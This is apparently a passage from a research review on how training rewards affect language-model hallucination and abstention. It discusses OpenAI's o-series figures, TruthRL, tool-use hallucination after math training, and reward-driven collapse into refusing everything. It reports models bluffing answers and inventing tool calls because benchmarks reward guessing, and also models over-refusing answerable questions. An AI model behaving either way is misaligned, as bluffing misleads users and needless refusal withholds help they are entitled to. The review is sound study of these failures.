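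However, answers can become less informative even when the number of correct claims stays the same. Saying that someone had a long career counts as much as giving the year they won a prize, and Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore drifted towards general statements that are trivially true. Helpfulness scores capture some of this loss, but a model assigns those scores too.

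*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of a model answering fewer questions. The researchers applied the Stanford team's method to Skywork-OR1-7B, a reasoning model, and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 229 to 130, but correct ones fell from 7 to 1, so its remaining answers were even less reliable. This is a harsh test, because the model knew almost none of the answers and the method was designed for long responses. Still, it shows that a model can make fewer errors entirely by refusing more often.

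Ren and colleagues also rewarded accurate claims in the model's reasoning before the final answer. In a second model, adding this reward to one for correct formatting raised the share of wrong answers from 74 to 81 percent. Checking the facts a model mentions while reasoning doesn't by itself teach it to decline to answer, but wrong answers fell to 58 percent once the reward also scored a refusal above a wrong answer and below a right one.

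Supervised training can also teach a model which claims to leave out. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models reason about 5,000 prompts, checked each reasoning step with VeriScore and a search engine, and labeled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to drop or soften claims based on unreliable steps. The models learned to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answers.

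When Luo and colleagues switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable" after training, the models wrote longer answers, and the opposite switch led to shorter ones. Training on the trimmed answers without the labels produced about 40 percent of the improvement on Qwen3 14B and 60 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the gain came from imitating more cautious answers.

Luo and colleagues also reran the VeriScore and no-contradiction rewards, and scored every model on a combination of accuracy and the number of correct claims, capping the credit for detail. On Qwen3 8B, the original model scored 65.6, the two reinforcement learning versions 65.2 and 65.8, and the supervised version 69.1. The supervised version's answers were also about 60 percent shorter than the original model's. Its lead of about three points is uncertain, because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than their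 rivals'. But reinforcement learning's large advantage over supervised training in the Qwen3 table came from comparing it with supervised training that copied whole responses, including their errors.

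## Pass-or-fail rewards and OpenAI's reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers commonly train them on math problems with a binary reward, so a model gets no reward for abstaining. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on questions about people. This result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination regardless of the reward.

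### What OpenAI measured

In the system card, or safety report, released with o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) said it trains all its o-series models "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". It tested three of them on SimpleQA and PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people based on public facts. The card lists the share of correct answers and a hallucination rate. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming both rates are shares of all questions.

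| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong over attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Its explanation for o3 was that the model "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more of both accurate and inaccurate claims. It added that more research was needed to find the cause.

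The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 points and o1 scores 47. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points.

But OpenAI doesn't explain why o3 attempts almost every PersonQA question when o1 left more than a third of them unanswered.

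### What the comparison can't isolate

All three models went through reinforcement learning, so the table compares only reinforcement-learned models. OpenAI didn't publish results for versions of them from before that stage, and the card doesn't describe the rewards. The models may also differ in size, pretraining data and supervised training. The o1 figures come from the latest version of that model at the time, which may differ from the one OpenAI launched.

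PersonQA is hard to assess. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test, and he doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it got. Outsiders can't work out how much of a gap in scores is due to chance without knowing how many questions the test has.

Results for OpenAI's other models also count against a simple link between reinforcement learning and hallucination. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a news story, gives PersonQA hallucination rates of 30 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for GPT-4.5, both chat models outside the o-series. The rate for o1 was lower than both, and OpenAI had measured 14.8 percent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (OpenAI, 2025). On the same test, o3 and o4-mini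 hallucinated more than either chat model.

The same story reports a separate test in which models summarized around 1,000 public documents. GPT-4o included unsupported statements in 1.5 percent of its summaries, and o3-mini did so in 0.8 percent. Reasoning models therefore don't necessarily make up more when they work from a supplied text, despite o3's errors when answering from memory.

### Math training and unanswerable problems

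Controlled experiments on open models give better evidence about the binary reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition math problems. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), and two were already instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They asked unanswerable questions before and after training and counted how often the models replied "I don't know".

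They used three sets of such questions. The first had 600 math word problems that people had labeled unanswerable. The second, SelfAware, had 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The third was their own set of 246 competition problems that a model had altered so that no one could solve them.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning on math and 8 percent afterwards. All four models declined less often on all three test sets after training, and 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test had a refusal rate below 10 percent. The models were already poor at declining before training, with average refusal rates between zero and 20 percent.

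To make the training data, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems so that they became unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. One original problem asked how many words Julie should write for a speech of 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words per minute. Without a key fact, such as the speed or the time limit, the question still looks normal. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the rewritten problems and judged 87 percent of them properly unanswerable, though they agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

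They then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with these altered ones and changed the reward only for those, giving "I don't know" a score of 1 and any other answer 0. On normal problems, "I don't know" still scored 0, like a wrong answer.

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems: ordinary training | With 10% altered problems | Declined SelfAware questions: ordinary training | With 10% altered problems | Accuracy on a 2023 math contest: ordinary training | With 10% altered problems |
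|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 57% | 47% |

A small share of altered problems was enough to make the three larger models abstain much more than they did before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model barely learned to abstain with 10 percent altered problems and needed 30 percent. Accuracy fell most on the contest in the table, which has only 40 questions, and fell by at most 5 points on the other four sets of solvable problems.

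### Why the share of unanswerable problems matters

The reward in this experiment is still pass-or-fail, so its effect takes some arithmetic to explain. Suppose the model gives a probability u to the problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability s if it is answerable. Saying "I don't know" then earns u on average, and attempting an answer earns (1 − u) · s. Abstaining pays when

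s < u / (1 − u)

If the model can't tell altered problems from normal ones, u is their share of the training data. With no altered problems, u is zero and abstaining never earns more reward than answering. With 1 percent, abstaining earns more only on problems the model has less than about a 1 percent chance of solving. That cutoff rises to 11 percent when 10 percent of problems are altered and to 43 percent when 30 percent are. At 50 percent, the model should decline everything. Raising the share of altered problems therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty for a wrong answer in the earlier threshold formula, and the share can also be set too high.

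The results roughly follow this pattern. A 1 percent share changed little. At 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent, and the Llama model's fell from 36 to 25 percent. Neither model declined everything, so both must have learned to recognize many of the altered problems.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they learned to spot defective questions. No one can answer the SelfAware questions used in the test, so declining them doesn't show that a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge. A model that declined everything would have scored 100 percent on SelfAware. The test sets of solvable problems covered only math and physics, so it is unclear whether the trained models also began to decline ordinary factual questions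 that they could have answered.

The experiment also didn't compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, so it can't show whether imitating worked solutions to the same problems would have reduced abstention as much. It does show that reinforcement learning with a binary reward can increase false answers on tasks outside its training, since training on competition math made the models attempt unanswerable factual questions.

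### False tool use after training on math

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found a similar side effect in a different kind of task. A model acting as an agent can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, by writing a command. They built a test around 296 tools and asked questions that only the matching tool could answer, such as the current time in Park Forest Village. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest reply in both cases is that the model can't do what the user asked. A second model judged whether the reply instead made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

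Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that involve no tools. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. As the model's math improved, its rate of false tool use rose steadily in both versions of the test. The increase appears only in a chart, so its exact size is unclear.

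They give numbers for training on tool use itself, and for a model trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Version of Qwen 7B | False tool use, no tools available | False tool use, irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After RL on tool use, without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| After RL on tool use, with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% |
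| Trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |

The imitation result is relevant to the comparison because imitation is a form of behavior cloning. Llama-3.1-8B also showed this pattern. When no tools were available, its hallucination rate was 62.5 percent in the standard version and 96.3 percent in the version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The imitating models may differ from the standard ones in other ways, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to reasoning. But these results don't suggest that supervised training is the safer method.

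Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, drives the increase. Their best evidence is the pair of tool-use runs, which had the same data, reward and settings and differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. But the run with reasoning also improved more on the training task, from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the run without reasoning. Some of the extra false tool use could come from the model learning to call tools more, rather than from the reasoning itself. Separating the two effects would require comparing the runs at the same score.

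Turning reasoning on and off in a finished model avoids this problem. Turning it on in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B raised false tool use from 4.1 to 5.4 percent when no tools were available and from 36.2 to 56.8 percent when an irrelevant one was. For the 32B version, the increases were from 5.1 to 8.8 percent and from 46.6 to 50.7 percent. Three of these four changes are small, and none comes close to the jump after training on tool use. The prompt for reasoning models may also have encouraged calls, since it told them to think first and then carry out a function call.

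The trained model was only slightly worse at following instructions in general, with its score on the IFEval test falling from 62.4 to 59.8. Explicitly telling it not to use tools that hadn't been provided lowered false tool use only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. DPO on pairs that preferred honest replies lowered the rate to 55.8 percent, still well above the starting rate, and erased about half of the gain on the training task.

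### Guessing and the comparison between responses

In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) blames the reward. He argues that training on GSM8K taught the model always to answer, because a response without the right number received no reward, and that the model kept doing so on tasks where it should have declined.

GRPO shows where such pressure comes from. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem, of which one is correct, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125. Leaving out a scaling step, the algorithm scores each response by subtracting this average from its reward. The correct response gets +0.875, while the wrong answers and "I don't know" all get −0.125, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer.

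If all eight responses fail, though, every difference is zero and nothing changes. At least under this algorithm, then, a binary reward discourages "I don't know" only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Training can make the model guess about aliens or missing tools only if the model carries over a habit of guessing from those problems, as Kang and colleagues' models carried guessing habits from unfamiliar training questions to unfamiliar test questions.

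Ravikumar's explanation is compatible with the one that Yin and colleagues prefer. A model that writes out its reasoning may get more problems right some of the time, and so meet more cases in which answering earns more reward than abstaining. But the run without reasoning had the same reward and changed much less, so the reward alone can't explain the size of the effect.

AbstentionBench also provides evidence that training for reasoning reduces abstention. Ravikumar reports that it found an average drop of 24 percent across 20 datasets, though that figure is based on only two pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models.

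### OpenAI's later explanation

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues offered a general account of why hallucination begins in pretraining and survives the later stages.

The account of pretraining compares writing true statements with a simpler task, which is to label statements as true or false. Anyone with a language model can turn it into such a labeler by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test for the labeler is half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

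err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the labeler gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). V is the set of true statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose a model writes only about people's birthdays. It has learned the birthdays of half the people, and for everyone else it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. The labeler is right about everyone in the first half. For the other half, no date is probable enough, so the labeler marks every statement false, including the true ones. True statements about these people make up a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 25 percent. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and the model is calibrated, so the bound is 2 × 25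 − 0.3, or about 49.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 49.9 percent, because it is almost always wrong about the unfamiliar half.

This example involves no demonstrator or reward. Models make errors on facts that follow no pattern, and also on tasks they represent badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning can therefore prevent errors when the model is able to work out the answer, but it can't recover a birthday the model never learned. PersonQA and SimpleQA consist largely of questions about such facts.

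Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training because of the tests companies compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a scale, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A company that compares its candidate models on these tests will tend to choose the ones that guess.

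This argument is about how companies select models as much as how they train them, and it doesn't establish which reward OpenAI used for o3. OpenAI's blog post on the paper says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

### o4-mini and its successor

Their main example is the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as its successor.

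| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong over attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points per 100 questions. If the leaderboard also subtracts even 0.05 points for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini wins. The newer model didn't abstain at random. If o4-mini had declined a random half of the questions, it would have given about 12 correct and 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 and 26.

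The figures for o4-mini differ a little from those in its system card, where OpenAI had reported 20 percent correct and 79 percent hallucinated. On a test of more than 4,000 questions, chance alone would rarely move a result by four points, so the model or the test procedure probably changed. That is a reason not to read much into the two-point accuracy gap between o1 and o3 on the same test.

The improvement shows that a model can reason before it answers and still decline half of the questions. Kalai and colleagues also report that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself makes models bluff. But they don't say what OpenAI changed in training. The drop from 75 to 26 percent could have come from a different reward, new supervised examples or something else, so it isn't evidence for reinforcement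 learning.

### Newer models from several companies

In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule stated in the prompt, a format they call an open rubric. The rules corresponded to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

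All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining all the questions.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary grading, the method reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the method improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the models weren't supposed to abstain, so they picked the better of their two answers.

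With an open rubric, GPT-5-mini also went from being less accurate than o4-mini to more accurate, which suggests that the newer model had only been declining to guess and hadn't lost knowledge.

Models also score poorly on other tests that penalize errors. Ravikumar cites an index by Jackson and colleagues (2025) that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives no points for abstaining. Only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on it.

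GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model that is no longer the company's newest, still guesses often. According to the website Live in the Future, it answered 57 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86 percent. That rate covers only the 43 percent of questions that it did not answer correctly, so wrong answers make up about 37 percent of all questions, or 0.65 for every correct one. The site instead reports about 1.51 false answers for every correct one, compared with about 0.63 for Anthropic's Claude, apparently because it divided 86 by 57.

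If the site calculated Claude's ratio in the same way, that number is also too high. Correcting it would mean multiplying 0.63 by the share of questions Claude didn't answer correctly, which would lower it. Claude would still do better, by a margin that depends on its accuracy. The two companies' models differ in their pretraining data and in every later stage of training, so the gap can't be attributed to how either company uses reinforcement learning.

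## Rewarding "I don't know": the TruthRL comparison

Song and colleagues taught models to abstain by adding unanswerable problems to the training data. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the score for "I don't know" on every question. They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, R-Tuning, RLHF and a binary reward, using the same models and test questions throughout. No other study comes as close to a direct test of the OpenAI argument. The researchers, most of them at Meta, are a different group from the one that made SimpleQA. They released the paper in September 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

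### Why a binary reward gives no push towards abstaining

TruthRL's ternary reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". By the threshold formula, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining under the ternary reward only when the model has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. Under the binary reward, answering is never worse than abstaining.

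Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO. With the scaling step that the earlier GRPO example left out, each response's score relative to its group is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The TruthRL paper gives an example with a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under the binary reward both score −1, so both get an advantage of zero and training doesn't move the model towards abstaining. Under the ternary reward the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The abstention then gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so training moves the model towards abstaining.

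The ternary reward changes the result for the previous section's group of eight, which had one correct response, six wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.625, so the abstention scores above average and training encourages it. If five responses were correct and two wrong, the average would be +0.375 and training would discourage abstaining. Training switches from encouraging abstention to discouraging it once correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which is the same 50 percent threshold as before.

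The training runs were mostly consistent with this reasoning. Abstention quickly fell to almost zero under the binary reward. Under the ternary reward, abstention rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions and fell in groups with at least one correct answer.

### Results from memory

TruthRL trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had already been trained as assistants, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. It tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, two of which, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require combining several facts. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if unsure. A larger Llama model compared each answer with a reference.

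These are the averages over the four tests for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong over attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Supervised, true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 74% |
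| RL, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| RL, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The two RL rows are the cleanest comparison, because the algorithm, data and starting model were the same and only the score for abstaining changed, from −1 in the binary model to 0 in the ternary one. Wrong answers fell from 63.3 to 20.5 percent and correct ones from 36.7 to 31.0. The ternary model declined 48.5 percent of questions. If it would otherwise have answered as the binary model did, it would have been right on about one in eight of those, which makes them over-refusals. Kang and colleagues had found the same reversal when they changed the score for abstaining from −3 to 0.

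The result strongly supports claim 3, that a reward scoring abstention between a correct and a wrong answer teaches a model when to abstain. The ternary model was wrong on 40 percent of the questions it attempted, down from 62 percent before training, so it had learned to decline the questions it was likely to get wrong, not just to decline more often. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer with retrieved documents, the ternary model declined 84.5 percent and got the rest wrong. The supervised and binary models got nearly all of these questions wrong.

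The binary row is also evidence against the broad claim that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination. Training with the binary reward made the model more accurate, but it also raised the rate of wrong answers by 10 points because the model stopped abstaining. With retrieved documents, the binary reward did reduce wrong answers, from 54.1 to 47.7 percent, because the model became much better at finding the answer in the documents. The ternary reward reduced them to 18.8 percent.

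### What the supervised baselines can show

The result of supervised training on the true answers fits claim 1, that imitating answers it doesn't know teaches a model to guess. The model declined 15 percent of questions before this training and none after it. But training with the binary reward had the same effect, so imitation isn't the only way to make a model stop abstaining. The team also didn't train a version only on answers the model already knew, which would have shown whether the unknown answers caused the change or whether any data without abstentions would have caused it.

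The 7-point drop in accuracy probably happened because the team trained this model on reference answers without any reasoning. Extra guessing doesn't explain the drop, because a model that attempts more questions should get more of them right. On GSM8K, the school math test, the same kind of training cut accuracy from 83 to 16 percent. The reinforcement learning models wrote their own reasoning throughout, and the ternary one scored 85 percent. Part of the gap between supervised and reinforcement training in the table therefore comes from whether the model reasons before answering.

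R-Tuning, which teaches "I don't know" by example on questions the model gets wrong, is relevant to claim 2. On Llama it cut correct answers by 38 percent and wrong ones by 37 percent, about what declining questions at random would do. This is limited evidence that supervised training can't teach a model which questions to decline, because the test was hard for R-Tuning. It too learned from bare answers, and on GSM8K it declined 91 percent of the problems and solved 2 percent.

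The R-Tuning baseline also used a very different cutoff for abstaining from the one in the reward. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target only if none was right. A question that the model gets right 1 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of keeping its true answer as the target. So the R-Tuning data taught the model to answer questions it almost always gets wrong, while abstaining earned a higher expected ternary reward whenever the model's chance of being right was below 50 percent. A fair baseline would have used a cutoff of 50 percent.

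The team's other supervised baseline, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), avoids the first problem by training on the model's own reasoning. If any of 256 tries reaches the right answer, RFT trains on one that does. Otherwise it trains on a trace that ends in "I don't know". On Llama, it kept accuracy at 31.7 percent, but wrong answers rose slightly, to 56.8 percent. RFT used the same lenient cutoff, so we can't tell from this result what well-placed abstentions with reasoning would achieve.

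The results are closer on Qwen. The model trained with R-Tuning was wrong on 11.3 percent of questions and right on 9.8 percent, while the model trained with the ternary reward was wrong on 12.9 percent and right on 18.6 percent. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns none, R-Tuning's model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 5.5 points. At that penalty, both models score far below zero, so a model that declined every question would beat them. The ternary model scores above zero only at penalties below about 1.4, and R-Tuning's only below about 0.9.

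### What the RLHF baseline can show

Training on human feedback (RLHF) did worse than the ternary reward on both models. On Llama, it raised wrong answers from 53.1 to 57.8 percent and lowered correct ones from 32.1 to 20.7 percent. This fits doubts about the claim that RLHF, as developers practice it, rewards abstaining over a wrong answer (claim 4). But the effect varied by test. On CRAG, which covers the same subject matter as the training set, RLHF cut wrong answers from 44.5 to 35.3 percent. On Natural Questions, it raised them from 49.2 to 60.8 percent and nearly halved accuracy.

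The paper doesn't explain how the team trained this baseline, such as who or what compared the answers or whether the raters could check facts. Claim 4 depends on those details. Meta had also given Llama 3.1 8B preference training and taught it to refuse some questions it consistently got wrong, so the model in the "None" row had already been through an RLHF-style process. The comparison shows that this extra round of human-feedback training didn't help, but it provides little evidence about RLHF in general.

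*Rejection Improves Reliability* proposed a related method, which trains on preferences that depend on whether the model knows the answer. In the TruthRL comparison, Llama trained with this method was wrong on 34.7 percent of questions and right on 24.9 percent, much better than with RLHF on both counts but worse than with the ternary reward. This supports the idea that what the preferences favor matters more than whether training uses preferences.

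Learning from the model's latest answers also helped. Wei and colleagues tried DPO with retrieved documents, preferring "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions the model never got right, and a correct answer to a wrong one on the others. Llama then answered wrongly 51.1 percent of the time on average. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered this rate to 31.7 percent by the third round, but it rose to 42.8 percent in the fourth. With online training on the ternary reward, the rate was 18.8 percent. The DPO pairs used the same lenient cutoff as R-Tuning, so this gap also overstates the advantage of online training.

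### Larger models and longer answers

Most of the runs used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models benefited less. On CRAG, the ternary reward cut wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 percent for the 8B Llama model with documents, a fall of more than half. The rate fell by about a third for two larger models, from 27.1 to 18.2 percent for a 32B Qwen model and from 26.4 to 17.3 percent for a 70B Llama model. Across the four tests, the trained 70B model was wrong on 21 percent of questions, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was right on about 65 percent and the 70B model on about 51 percent, so GPT-5 still scores higher if each wrong answer subtracts one point.

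The answers were also short, with one reference each. The TruthRL experiments therefore did not test the harder case that Schulman worried about, where one response mixes true and false statements.

Whether 0 is the right reward for abstaining also depends on what developers want. Wei and colleagues tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which set confidence thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. As expected, abstention on CRAG rose from 15 to 24 to 34 percent, and wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent. They concluded that 0 gives the best balance, but their "truthfulness" score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is the same rule as the ternary reward with 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model trained with 0.5 would score 3 points per 100 questions and the one trained with 0 would score −2.

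### A strict checker can silence the model

TruthRL normally uses a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. When the team replaced this judge with a simple rule-based check in one test, the trained model declined about 96 percent of the CRAG questions and got essentially none right.

One likely reason is that a simple rule rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is that she has never won it but was nominated twice, and the model answered 0. The language model grading the answer marked it correct, but a rule that compares strings would probably have marked it wrong.

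TruthRL's ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a checker recognizes only a share d of correct answers and marks the rest wrong, a model that is right with probability p earns 2pd − 1 on average by answering. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining only when pd is above 0.5. If d is 0.7, the model needs about a 71 percent chance of being right. If d is 0.5 or less, answering never earns more than abstaining, even when the model is certain. A binary reward works better with such a checker, because abstaining never earns more than answering.

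### When the model never tries abstaining

Goldberg had warned that rewards can't reinforce a reply the model never writes. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found this problem on Hendrycks MATH, a set of hard math problems with open-ended answers. Their starting model, IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite, replied "I don't know" to 0.03 percent of the problems even when the prompt allowed it.

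After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained. Wrong answers still fell from 54 to 34 percent, because the model got better at math and solved 66 percent of the problems instead of 46.

Goldberg proposed teaching "I don't know" by example first. Jha and colleagues tried this by replacing a random 30 percent of the training answers with "I don't know", then running reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. The model abstained on 39 percent of the problems, solved 35 percent and got 26 percent wrong. The warm-up solved the exploration problem, but compared with reinforcement learning alone it avoided 8 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost 31 correct ones, a tradeoff that almost no user would accept.

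### A small change in the reward can flip the model

Multiple-choice questions avoid the exploration problem, because "I don't know" can be one of the options. Jha and colleagues added it to questions from Indian medical entrance exams and trained Granite and the 4B version of Qwen 3, varying the score for abstaining. A correct answer always scored +1 and a wrong one −1. The thresholds in the table follow from the earlier formula.

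| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10.3% | 41% |

Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the score rose by about half a point. Before training, when it had to answer every question, it was right 46.8 percent of the time. That lies between the thresholds of 37.5 and 50 percent, which explains where it switched. By the earlier arithmetic, a model with that accuracy that couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would answer everything at the lower threshold and nothing at the higher one, and Granite came close to that. It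 had some ability to tell them apart, since at a score of 0 it was right on 71 percent of the few questions it attempted, but not enough to keep answering as the score rose.

Qwen was right 67.5 percent of the time before training, above every threshold in the table, and it never collapsed. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 61 to 82 percent as the score for abstaining went up, so it was choosing well which questions to answer. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump in Granite's abstention from 7 to 78 percent is far too large to be chance.

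### Why a penalized model can stop answering

The Granite result is what you would expect from a sensible test-taker who is bad at judging what they know. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that training can stop a model from answering even questions it reliably gets right.

They treat the decision to answer as a gate. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the number inside the network that controls it, so that a = σ(v). With a plain policy-gradient method, the basic form of reinforcement learning, each training step changes v in proportion to

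a(1 − a) · [ p − c(1 − p) − β(v − v₀) ]

The first part of the bracket is the average score for answering, where p is the chance of being right and c is the penalty for being wrong. The last part, where v₀ is the starting value, comes from the penalty for drifting from the starting model and should pull the model back if it drifts too far.

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the pull back to the starting model. It shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering, so a model that has stopped answering gets almost no signal to start again. For example, if the starting model answers 88 percent of questions, v₀ is about 2. The pull back is 0.5β when the answer rate has fallen to 50 percent, but only about 0.001β when it has fallen to 0.01 percent, even though the model is then much further from where it started.

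If each question had its own v, this wouldn't matter much, because easy questions would push their own v up. In a real network, many questions share parameters, so the losses on hard questions also push down v for easy ones. Che and colleagues show that collapse needs three conditions in their model: answering every question scores below zero on average, questions share a limited signal for deciding whether to answer, and abstaining is an option during training.

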